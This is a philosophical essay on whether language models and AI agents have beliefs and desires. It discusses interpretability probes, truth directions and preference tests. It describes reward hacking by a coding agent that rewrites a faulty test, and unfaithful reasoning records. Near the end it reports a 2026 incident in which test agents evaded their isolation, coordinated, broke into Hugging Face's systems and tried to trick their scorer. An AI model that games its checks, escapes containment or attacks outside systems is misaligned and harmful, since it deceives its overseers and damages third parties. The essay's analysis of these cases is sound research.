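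Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of belief, so he thinks a robot without any would be at most a borderline believer. He proposes the term "belief*", pronounced like "belief", for such systems. It requires only the right behaviour and the right connections with other states defined by behaviour. Suppose a nursing robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday and someone has secretly moved them. The robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, and asks who took the pills. We would naturally say that the robot thought they were in the drawer, just as older children say of Jill and her toy. Schwitzgebel expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk and that the meaning of "belief" will change.

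Even belief* requires stability. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then corrected this to cobalt by the end of the same reply. He concluded that the language models of the time had beliefs* about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but probably not about the order of the elements.

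## Do AI systems have internal states that work as beliefs?

Schwitzgebel judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet by its answers. A representationalist would also want to look inside the model for a state that represents the proposition and plays the causal role of a belief. Nobody can record every neuron in a person's brain, but researchers with access to the language model itself can record every number it computes.

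### How to read a model's activations

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then adjusts each list separately. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "It looks like rain, so take an", the word "umbrella" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write a reply, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

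A model's activations are the numbers that change with the text it reads. Its weights were set in training and stay the same. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a model's standing representations would be in its weights, while its activations would hold whatever it represents as it reads a particular text.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. To build one for truth, researchers take three steps:

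1. They run the model on many sentences that they know to be true or false, and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from the activations alone, without seeing the sentences.
3. They test it on sentences that it was not trained on.

The simplest probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and label the sentence true if the total is above some threshold. If such a probe labels new sentences accurately, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that usually goes with it.

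### The model that learned Othello

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published the best-known study using probes to find how a model represents its subject. They trained a small language model on the board game Othello, giving it only lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, and never describing the rules or the board. The model learned to continue games with legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board.

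The researchers tested whether the model had memorised games instead of learning how the board changes. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they chose one and removed every game that starts with it from the training data. The model did just as well on games from this missing quarter.

The activations might still record only the moves, with the probe itself computing the board from them. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations so that a black square would read as white. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

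It is harder to say what these states represent. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the results look very different if researchers classify squares by whose turn it is rather than by colour. Someone who trains a probe for "black" may therefore miss how the model divides up the board. Other researchers found that the model seems to choose moves by applying thousands of narrow rules to the board rather than a few general ones. This makes its reasoning less like Ana's, but the rules still depend on a representation of the board.

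The Othello model therefore has states that track the board and guide its moves. It is less clear whether the model wants anything, because it was trained to predict moves, not to win.

### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from rival theories of what makes an internal state represent something:

1. It carries information about the thing.
2. It has effects on what the system does.
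3. Those effects resemble ordinary reasoning.
4. The relations among the system's states mirror relations in the world.
5. Some process of selection, such as evolution, produced it.

They argue that language models meet all five conditions. The Othello probes support the first. The altered boards support the second, as do the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku that replaced Texas with California. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for rhyming words in the same model that became active before it wrote the line ending in those words.

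For the third condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on those and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it could solve new problems too. Researchers who examined it found that it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there.

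Other evidence concerns uncertainty. Suppose that Ana's town has settled spells, when it rains on 20 per cent of days, and unsettled spells, when it rains on 80 per cent. Each night the spell has a one-in-ten chance of changing. Ana can see the rain but not the kind of spell. If she starts by giving each kind a probability of 0.5 and the first day is wet, the probability that the spell is unsettled rises to 0.8. Because the spell may change overnight, the probability for the next day is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Researchers call such a set of probabilities, here 0.74 for unsettled and 0.26 for settled, a belief state.

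In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from processes like this one and found the belief states in their activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the result to ordinary language models, which had to infer each process from a long sequence in the prompt. Probes might find belief states even in a model that represented only the probabilities of the next symbol. In Ana's town, for example, the chance of rain tomorrow, about 0.64, already determines the 0.74. But in some processes, two belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol and different ones for later symbols. Across 40 processes, the probes recovered more about the hidden state than next-symbol predictions could supply, and the surplus was larger where it should be in theory. If the models use these states, the states resemble the probability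 of rain in Putnam's automaton.

The fourth condition treats representations like maps. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples describing the position of a single 1 in a grid of zeros. After examples from only the north and east, it could also describe positions in the south and west. It similarly generalised from the numerical codes for reds to those for blues. But a structure can match several parts of the world equally well, so meeting this condition isn't enough to determine what a state is about.

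The fifth condition comes from biology and concerns why a system has a state. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving things because toads with that state caught more flies. Training selects weights in a similar way, by keeping changes that improve prediction. Sceptics reply that this selects for predicting words, not for representing the world, and they call language models "stochastic parrots". But representing the world may be a good way to predict words. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people form many true beliefs. Training may therefore have produced representations, but only experiments can show that it has.

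Some results are evidence against attributing beliefs to language models. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail on "B is A", the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a real thinker would not have. GPT-4o and similar models could not solve simple variants of a well-known puzzle about what other people know. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to some degree. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether these representations guide behaviour consistently enough across prompts to be beliefs.

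### Looking for truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more than representation. A model might represent the proposition that Paris is in Japan without taking it to be true. They look for an internal mark that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false, and set four conditions for calling it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the mark is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
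- **Coherence:** a sentence and its negation get opposite marks, rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark, and the method also works for sentences joined by words such as "and".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the mark works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the mark, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

Each condition is a matter of degree. Most researchers have looked for the mark in the form of a "truth direction". A model's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and true sentences might lie further along some line through that space than false ones.

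Early probes seemed to find internal states that work as beliefs. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy in telling true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this.

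A toy example shows how a probe can fail in this way. Suppose that each sentence produces only two activations:

| Sentence | True or false | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on only the first two sentences might add the activations, which gives 2 for the true sentence and −2 for the false one. The sum is 0 for both sentences with "not", so the probe can't distinguish the true one from the false one. A probe trained on all four sentences has to use the first activation, which correctly separates true from false in every case.

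Bürger and colleagues concluded that real models have something like these two activations. As Friedman and Duede describe their work, models have a general truth direction, which carries over to new topics, and a second direction that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede think a model would be very unlike us if it had a whole direction for truth that it seldom used. They may be right, but nobody knows how Ana's brain marks a sentence as true, and it may also record the word "not" separately.

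Unlike accuracy, the coherence of a model's beliefs can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train probes without labels for which sentences were true. However, a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence instead of whether it is true. Those beliefs are also roughly coherent, and they match the truth for most of the sentences that researchers use for testing. The sentences that would distinguish the two properties are often ones whose truth is in dispute, so researchers can't use them to test for accuracy.

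Accuracy is also a strange requirement for beliefs, since people have false ones. A model trained only on chemistry books from 1750 ought to believe in phlogiston. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonable belief might be the better standard in principle, but they choose truth because it is easier to check and better explains why a model succeeds. Davidson's interpreter likewise starts by assuming that a stranger is right about most obvious things.

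Evidence is mixed on whether language models represent truth in the same way across different kinds of sentences and tasks. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark at first found different truth directions even for affirmative and negative sentences about cities, though they later argued that larger models have a clearer common direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, including across logical transformations and to question answering. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the direction depends heavily on the layer, appearing in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for tasks that need reasoning.

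This is to be expected if a model has to work out whether A and B are each true before it can judge "A and B", and a researcher who knows which layer to look in can allow for it. The other finding is a bigger problem for treating the direction as a sign of belief. Instructing the model to judge whether statements are correct changed the direction and how well probes generalised. Ana's belief that Paris is in France shouldn't depend on whether someone has asked her to check statements for accuracy.

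### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the supposed truth direction by altering activations along it while the models judged whether a statement was true or false. If a model then gives the wrong answer, it was probably relying on something in that direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes a similar test, in which shifting the activations switched the answer in almost every case for all the models except Qwen.

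A state that controls only the words "true" and "false" would also pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein's example sentence, "umbrellas help keep people dry", suggests a harder test. Suppose Ana asks a model what to take on a wet walk. If researchers push the model's state for the umbrella sentence towards falsity, the model should stop recommending an umbrella but still recommend a raincoat. The state would then function as the second belief in the action principle, the one about what an action will bring about.

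*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) goes beyond true-or-false labels and tests how truth directions affect a model's answers. The experiment used 1,024 factual questions and Llama-8B, a model far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. When the researchers added the directions to the model's activations, most of those found for one particular domain made it favour correct answers more, but the general direction made it favour them less. A direction for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, reduced this preference even more. So the general direction, which best met the demand for uniformity, did worse on use than most of the narrower directions, which were not uniform. This is some evidence that models keep several partial marks of truth rather than one.

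The most favourable result so far comes from *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), which tested all four conditions together. (The heads are attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.) Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some undemanding versions of functionalism. That is a fair reading, but a belief has to change behaviour in a sensible way, and showing that the changes are reliable does not establish this.

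Even a sensible change is hard to recognise without knowing the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, although the two will say different things. Ramsey faced the same problem with people, whose beliefs and desires are both unknown. He proposed offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it may not want money.

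### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede have a more basic objection, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 distinction between *believing* something and *accepting* it. Suppose Ana is organising a wedding and thinks it will probably stay dry. A downpour would ruin the day, so she plans as if it will rain and hires a tent. She accepts that it will rain without believing it. What people believe should depend on their evidence and stay the same from one situation to the next, but what they accept can also depend on what is at stake. Ana might ignore the same small chance of rain when she plans a picnic.

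An accepted proposition can meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. People act on what they accept, try to keep it consistent, and can accept propositions on any subject. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief. They favor varying the evidence and the stakes and observing how the model behaves across many settings.

This is a good criticism of the experiments so far, but researchers could use probes in the test it calls for. They could give a model a forecast with either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of rain, and ask it to plan either a picnic or a wedding. The model's internal mark for "it will rain" behaves like a belief if it changes with the forecast but not with the occasion, and more like acceptance if it changes with the occasion. The hard part, as Friedman and Duede say of any such study, would be designing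 the data, since the probe would first have to work equally well in all four cases.

Poulis and colleagues' result gives the objection some support, because an instruction to judge statements is not evidence about Paris. But when a probe fails under new instructions, the model may have made the same judgement and encoded it differently. It is also unclear how steady a belief has to be. Friedman and Duede mention the view that people's beliefs come in fragments, which different situations bring out. That would explain how Henry can know where his keys are and still look in the wrong room. If people normally believe things this way, a model's inconsistency between prompts doesn't show that it merely accepts things.

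### Beliefs in a text file

Some AI systems store what they have observed and planned as ordinary sentences, which anyone can read without a probe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call them language agents. Their main example is a set of characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character had a text file of memories and used a language model, GPT-3.5, as follows:

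1. The program added each thing the character observed to the file, as an English sentence.
2. The language model scored the memories for importance and picked out the ones that were relevant to the situation.
3. It drew general conclusions from them, such as what the character valued, and the program added these to the file.
4. It wrote a plan for the day, which the character followed and could revise.

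One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting the other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions that Fodor set in 1987. The states must be able to be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), they must have effects, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. The sentences in the file seem to meet these conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of the agents that "their language of thought is English!" Lewis's definition gives the same result almost automatically, because the designers built the agents to fit the platitudes.

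These agents also have the separate beliefs that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find in their network. If a character's file states that the café closes at five, a programmer can delete that sentence without changing the rest. The program's records could also help with Inspector Clouseau's case, since a memory that the program never retrieved can't have influenced the plan through the file. But if the program retrieved the memories about both the hotel and the train, an investigator would have to look inside the language model to find out which one influenced the plan.

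That points to a weakness in the comparison with Fodor. Rule A responded only to the shape of RAIN, but a sentence in a Smallville file affects the character only after a language model has interpreted it, much as a note on Ana's refrigerator affects her only after she has read it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can hold some of a forgetful man's beliefs if he relies on it as other people rely on memory. But he has other beliefs that help him understand what he wrote. If GPT-3.5 had none, it is doubtful that giving it a file supplied them. And if the file and the model's weights disagree about when cafés usually close, only the agent's behaviour will show which it relies on.

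### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to produce a readable record like this for systems that don't write one themselves. He calls this thought logging. A second system would take in facts about a model's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the model's propositional attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which others. For Ana, such a log would show whether she took her umbrella because of the rain or because of her sister.

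Chalmers thinks researchers can begin without first settling whether AI systems have minds, because they can log "generalised" attitudes, a kind that even a thermostat has. But such a log would leave open whether its entries were beliefs in the sense that applies to Ana.

He expects the project to take decades. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log would be endless, and researchers would have to restrict it to active or important attitudes. Researchers must choose in advance what each probe detects, whereas a log should also reveal thoughts nobody expected. Tracing and editing stored facts has the same limitation.

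Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a model's activations as a short list of active features, avoid that problem because nobody has to specify the features first. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise, and one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But most of these features stand for concepts, not propositions. A log that lists "kill" and "humans" could come from a model representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have begun to work out how to recover combinations of concepts. Their probes first find a name and a country in the activations, then test whether the model has bound them together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". So far this works only for simple, artificial descriptions.

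Many recent models also write out what looks like a record of their reasoning before they answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such accounts are often wrong about why a model gave its answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited the knit to explain their choice among identical stockings.

Finally, a log has to record the attitude as well as the proposition. If a probe detects "the bridge will close" in a model that controls traffic, the model may be predicting the closure, considering it as a hypothetical, or trying to bring it about. Researchers can train a probe for belief because they know which sentences are true, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals.

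## When do beliefs and goals explain what an AI agent does?

Researchers have no list of a model's goals, so they have to infer them from what it does. An interpretationist thinks this is enough to say that the model has those goals, provided that they explain its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. Inferring goals matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor so that they can work on a task for many steps.

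Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program and supplies some tests that the repaired program should pass. The agent edits the code until the tests pass. It may want a program that works, want only to pass the tests, or just be repeating a routine that its training rewarded. The company can't tell from this one job, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Now suppose one of the tests is faulty and rejects every correct program. We would expect an agent that wants a working program to leave the code alone and report the test. We would expect an agent that wants passing tests to make the program incorrect or rewrite the test. An agent that follows a routine will probably go on editing and testing as before. To show that a goal explains what the agent does, researchers need a change like this, for which that explanation and its rivals lead to different predictions.

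### Games, code and changing prompts

Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play both roles. The older version tended to make higher offers as the proposer when it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder after it had played the proposer.

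Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But it is hard to tell which beliefs and desires produced the results. The older version may have raised its offers because it now expected responders to refuse low ones, a change of belief, or because it now cared more about the responder, a change of desire. Ramsey's problem of two unknowns arises here too. A game in which the responder can't refuse would help to separate these explanations, since only the change of desire should then raise the offer.

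Coding agents provide more evidence. They break a large job into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Many write out a plan and then follow it. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user, but they see three complications:

- The goals come from the user's instructions.
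- Each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs.
- Training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape what the agent does, and there may be no clear order of priority among them. Raphaël Millière argues that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt.

It seems not to matter where a goal comes from. Ana wanted to return her sister's umbrella because her sister had asked for it back. A belief doesn't have to last long either, as Byrne's example of the rabbit in the wood suggests. Millière makes the more serious point that if an agent's behaviour changes whenever someone rewords the request, no single goal will predict what it does for long.

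Goldstein and Levinstein also regard this instability as perhaps the greatest threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, so an agent that plays chess in one session needn't share any goals with one that writes poetry in another. Alternatively, a model may have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users because it doesn't always say what it believes. This second reply could explain away almost any inconsistency. To test it, researchers would need to find out what pleases a user independently of what the model said.

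In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would rightly suspect cheating or memorisation. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but this is weak evidence that they can't count. A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters.

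This excuse has the independent support that Pietroski and Rey asked for, because the way a model divides up words should also explain mistakes in spelling and rhyming. People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although the story is about Noah, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer.

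Grzankowski and colleagues think we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models by default, unless we find good evidence against doing so. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but the owner of an agent that will work unsupervised for a week needs to know which of its apparent goals will persist when circumstances change. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on this inconclusive and propose repeating the game experiments under many different prompts to see whether the strategies stay the same.

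### Do a model's choices fit one set of preferences?

Another approach is to offer a model many choices and test whether a single set of preferences could explain them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average score and allowed for random variation around it, since a model's choices can differ from one occasion to the next.

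Such a model of choice makes predictions that can fail. Suppose the difference between any two scores varies with a standard deviation of 1. If outcome A scores one unit more than B on average, and B one unit more than C, the language model should choose A over B about 84 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. A then scores two units more than C on average, so the language model should choose A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If it did so only 60 per cent of the time, these scores would be wrong.

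Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted this pattern better. One of their measures was how often preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), as many of the music students' choices were. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three, because two of the eight possible results are circular. The figure for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

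These results are better than Davidson and Suppes got from their music students, but they concern only models' stated preferences. The questionnaires about exercise showed how far people's behaviour can depart from their stated intentions, and nobody in these experiments gave the models the outcomes they chose. The scores can also mislead when a model always picks the first option. If researchers use both orders, it will choose each outcome half the time and appear indifferent, though it may not have compared the outcomes at all.

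The same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed with the format of the questions. A model's position on some values also poorly predicted its position on others. A consistent ranking under one format is therefore weak evidence of what a model will prefer under another.

Researchers can partly test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states without knowing its preferences. Suppose a model is advising Ana on whether to take her umbrella. On Monday it puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent and advises her to take it. On Tuesday it puts the chance at 60 per cent and advises her to leave it at home, although nothing else has changed. However bad it is to get wet or to carry an umbrella, if taking the umbrella is better at 30 per cent, it is also better at 60. So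 either the advice isn't based on the stated probabilities, or it doesn't depend on probabilities in the way decision theory requires.

### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Researchers often want to discuss what a model is trying to do without first settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers suggests a vocabulary for this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. Quasi-desires work the same way, and a system with both is a quasi-agent.

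The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether the system really believes anything and whether its states are like Ana's. It does not mean that those states are fake. If Dennett is right, many quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but if belief requires consciousness or an inner sentence, some are not. Either way, an engineer who says that the agent "quasi-believes" a file is in a certain folder can predict where the agent will look.

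Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. He is right that the prefix "quasi-" postpones the question. That is not a problem for predicting what an agent will do, but it would be for arguing from a model's quasi-desires that it can suffer.

Quasi-beliefs may also seem too easy to attribute, since even a thermostat has some, and with enough ingenuity we can interpret almost any behaviour in almost any way. Saying that an agent has a quasi-desire therefore tells us very little unless we add a further condition. Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern gives us one: the attribution must improve our predictions. A coding agent's quasi-desire for passing tests would meet this condition if the agent rewrote the faulty test, but the thermostat's quasi-desire would not.

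Even then, attributing a belief to an AI agent can lead us to expect things it won't do. If Ben believes that the shop shuts at five, we can rely on him to set off by half past four, to warn Ana, and to be surprised if he finds it open at six. An AI agent may do one of these things and not the others, so anyone who says it quasi-believes that the shop shuts at five also has to say in which situations that interpretation works.

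### The model, the character or the conversation

Before asking whether a goal is stable, researchers have to decide what is supposed to have it. Thousands of people may be using the same trained model at once, and it may be helping Ana argue for a new bypass while it helps Ben argue against one. If all such arguments express the model's beliefs, many of those beliefs contradict each other.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that a trained language model by itself has beliefs in the ordinary sense. It is a model of how words are distributed in human language, and it doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Shanahan thinks the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, so it suits the larger system better. He imagines a series of increasingly sophisticated systems and thinks talk of belief needs fewer qualifications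 with each one. A simple chatbot is not sophisticated enough for us to use the word in its full sense.

In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with a game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions has a particular object in mind throughout, but a chatbot may not. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. So there may have been no fact, before the reply, about which object the chatbot was thinking of. On their view, the model can continue the conversation as any of several characters, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

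We can predict what a character will do from its goals, even if whoever is playing it doesn't share them. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland, but someone who has forgotten the next line can guess it better from what Macbeth wants than from what the actor wants. Unlike an actor on stage, though, a model with tools can do real harm in character, such as deleting a company's files while playing a disgruntled employee.

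Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than the model or the hardware. A company may use different machines to compute the replies to Ana's first and second messages, and each machine also serves many other people. The thread is the record of the conversation, which the company feeds back into the model with each message, so it continues even when the machine changes. If Ana has said that she is walking on Saturday, the quasi-belief that she is doing so belongs to her thread and not to Ben's.

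A commenter on the Substack blog pauldfr, apparently Goldstein, takes a similar view. He suspects that much of the talk of role play comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He would instead assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, with roughly one agent per conversation.

This removes the contradiction about the bypass, but it could also hide a tendency that the conversations share. If the model flatters Ana in her conversation and Ben in his, whether it is playing a tutor or a travel agent, training probably produced one general tendency to please, not a separate desire in each conversation. Goals need not all belong to the same thing, and researchers can find out where each one belongs by varying one thing at a time. A goal that persists through every change of character and conversation is best assigned to the trained model. If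 it appears only when the model plays a certain character, it belongs to the character, and if it depends on what someone said earlier in the conversation, it belongs to the conversation.

### Two motives for one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems. According to its developers, about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the specified method. Each agent had to obtain a secret string of characters by that method, and an automatic scorer would determine whether it had succeeded. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

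In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the scorer worked, more than for answers they could steal. Two of the investigators are on the staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

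Both motives fit the break-in, since an agent might hope to find either answers or information about the scorer in Hugging Face's private data. Both also serve the further goal of getting a passing score. They differ in what the agent believes is keeping it from passing. An agent that thinks it lacks the answer should look for answers, while one that thinks it has the answer but that the scorer will reject it should look for information about the scorer.

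The agents' situation before the attack supports the second description. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they also believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the string in the wrong way, a problem that another copy of the answer would not have solved. Wijk and colleagues report that this belief was false, so a prediction based on how the scorer really worked would have been wrong, just as a prediction about Jill is wrong if it is based on where the toy really is.

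The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, and they used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. This classification showed an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89, so at least 86 had both. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was understanding or getting access to the scorer for around 60 per cent, and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

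This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the records to see how the scorer had treated earlier attempts. They did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused it to act, as Turpin's experiments showed.

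So it helps to ask what each motive predicts about an agent that already has its secret string:

| What happens next | If it mainly wants solutions | If it mainly wants to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a worked solution to its task | It stops searching | It keeps searching, unless the solution shows how scoring works |
| It finds the scorer's code but no solutions | It keeps searching | It stops searching and uses the code |
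| It learns that the scorer never reads the record | It may still look for a proper solution | It submits the string it has |

Part of what happened fits the right-hand column. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of results that would help the agents trick the scorer. But many agents, including the main organisers, had also finished their runs by then, so the drop doesn't clearly distinguish between the motives.

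The last row describes the best experiment. It resembles Adams and Dickinson's work with rats, except that it changes a belief and leaves the desire unchanged. The investigators had no access to the model behind most of the agents, so they could not run the experiment on that model.

A simpler description also predicts the agents' behaviour well. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period quickly joined the attack. Someone could have predicted this from the rule that agents on the board join in, without mentioning beliefs or desires, much as John can predict that Betty will stop at a red light. But if we attribute motives to the agents, we can also predict what they would look for once inside and what would make them lose interest.

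Other behaviour is hard to explain by the wish for a passing score. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing to test an idea for the other agents. The classifier found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100. This may have been a desire or a habit left over from training. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. If they kept helping when the help was plainly useless, as the rats with 500 pellets kept pressing, that would suggest a habit.

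One agent considered running an experiment that might help if the scorer rejected its answer. It wrote that the experiment would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 per cent, and then dropped the idea. On those figures, dropping it was sensible for an agent that wanted to pass. We can't tell from a single case whether the figures caused the decision, but hundreds of such decisions would make a good test, particularly if some agents changed their estimates halfway through.

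### Full attribution or more tests?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this is already more evidence than we need. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They begin with things that models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and rely on connections between mental states. The part of the argument about belief goes roughly like this:

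1. Language models answer questions.
2. To answer a question, one has to know things.
3. To know something, one has to believe it.
4. So language models have beliefs.

A sceptic will dispute the first step or the second. A station departure board gives correct answers about trains without knowing anything, so giving correct answers is not the kind of answering that requires knowledge. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model also handles follow-up questions, corrects itself and explains what it meant. This makes the comparison unfair, and it shifts the argument from the word "answer" to the range of things a model can do, which the tests are meant to measure.

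Friedman and Duede explain that Cappelen and Dever adopt the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's account of desire, which lists several typical features of wanting something. Someone who wants to stay dry tends to do what they think will keep them dry, to be pleased when it seems they will, to think that staying dry is good, and to notice news about the weather. A system needs enough of these features, but not all of them. The ExploitGym agents did what they thought would get them a passing score, and they paid attention to information about the scorer. Some wrote excitedly when they discovered the other agents, but it is much less clear whether that was pleasure. The account doesn't specify how many features are enough, so two people could agree on all this and still disagree about whether the agents wanted anything.

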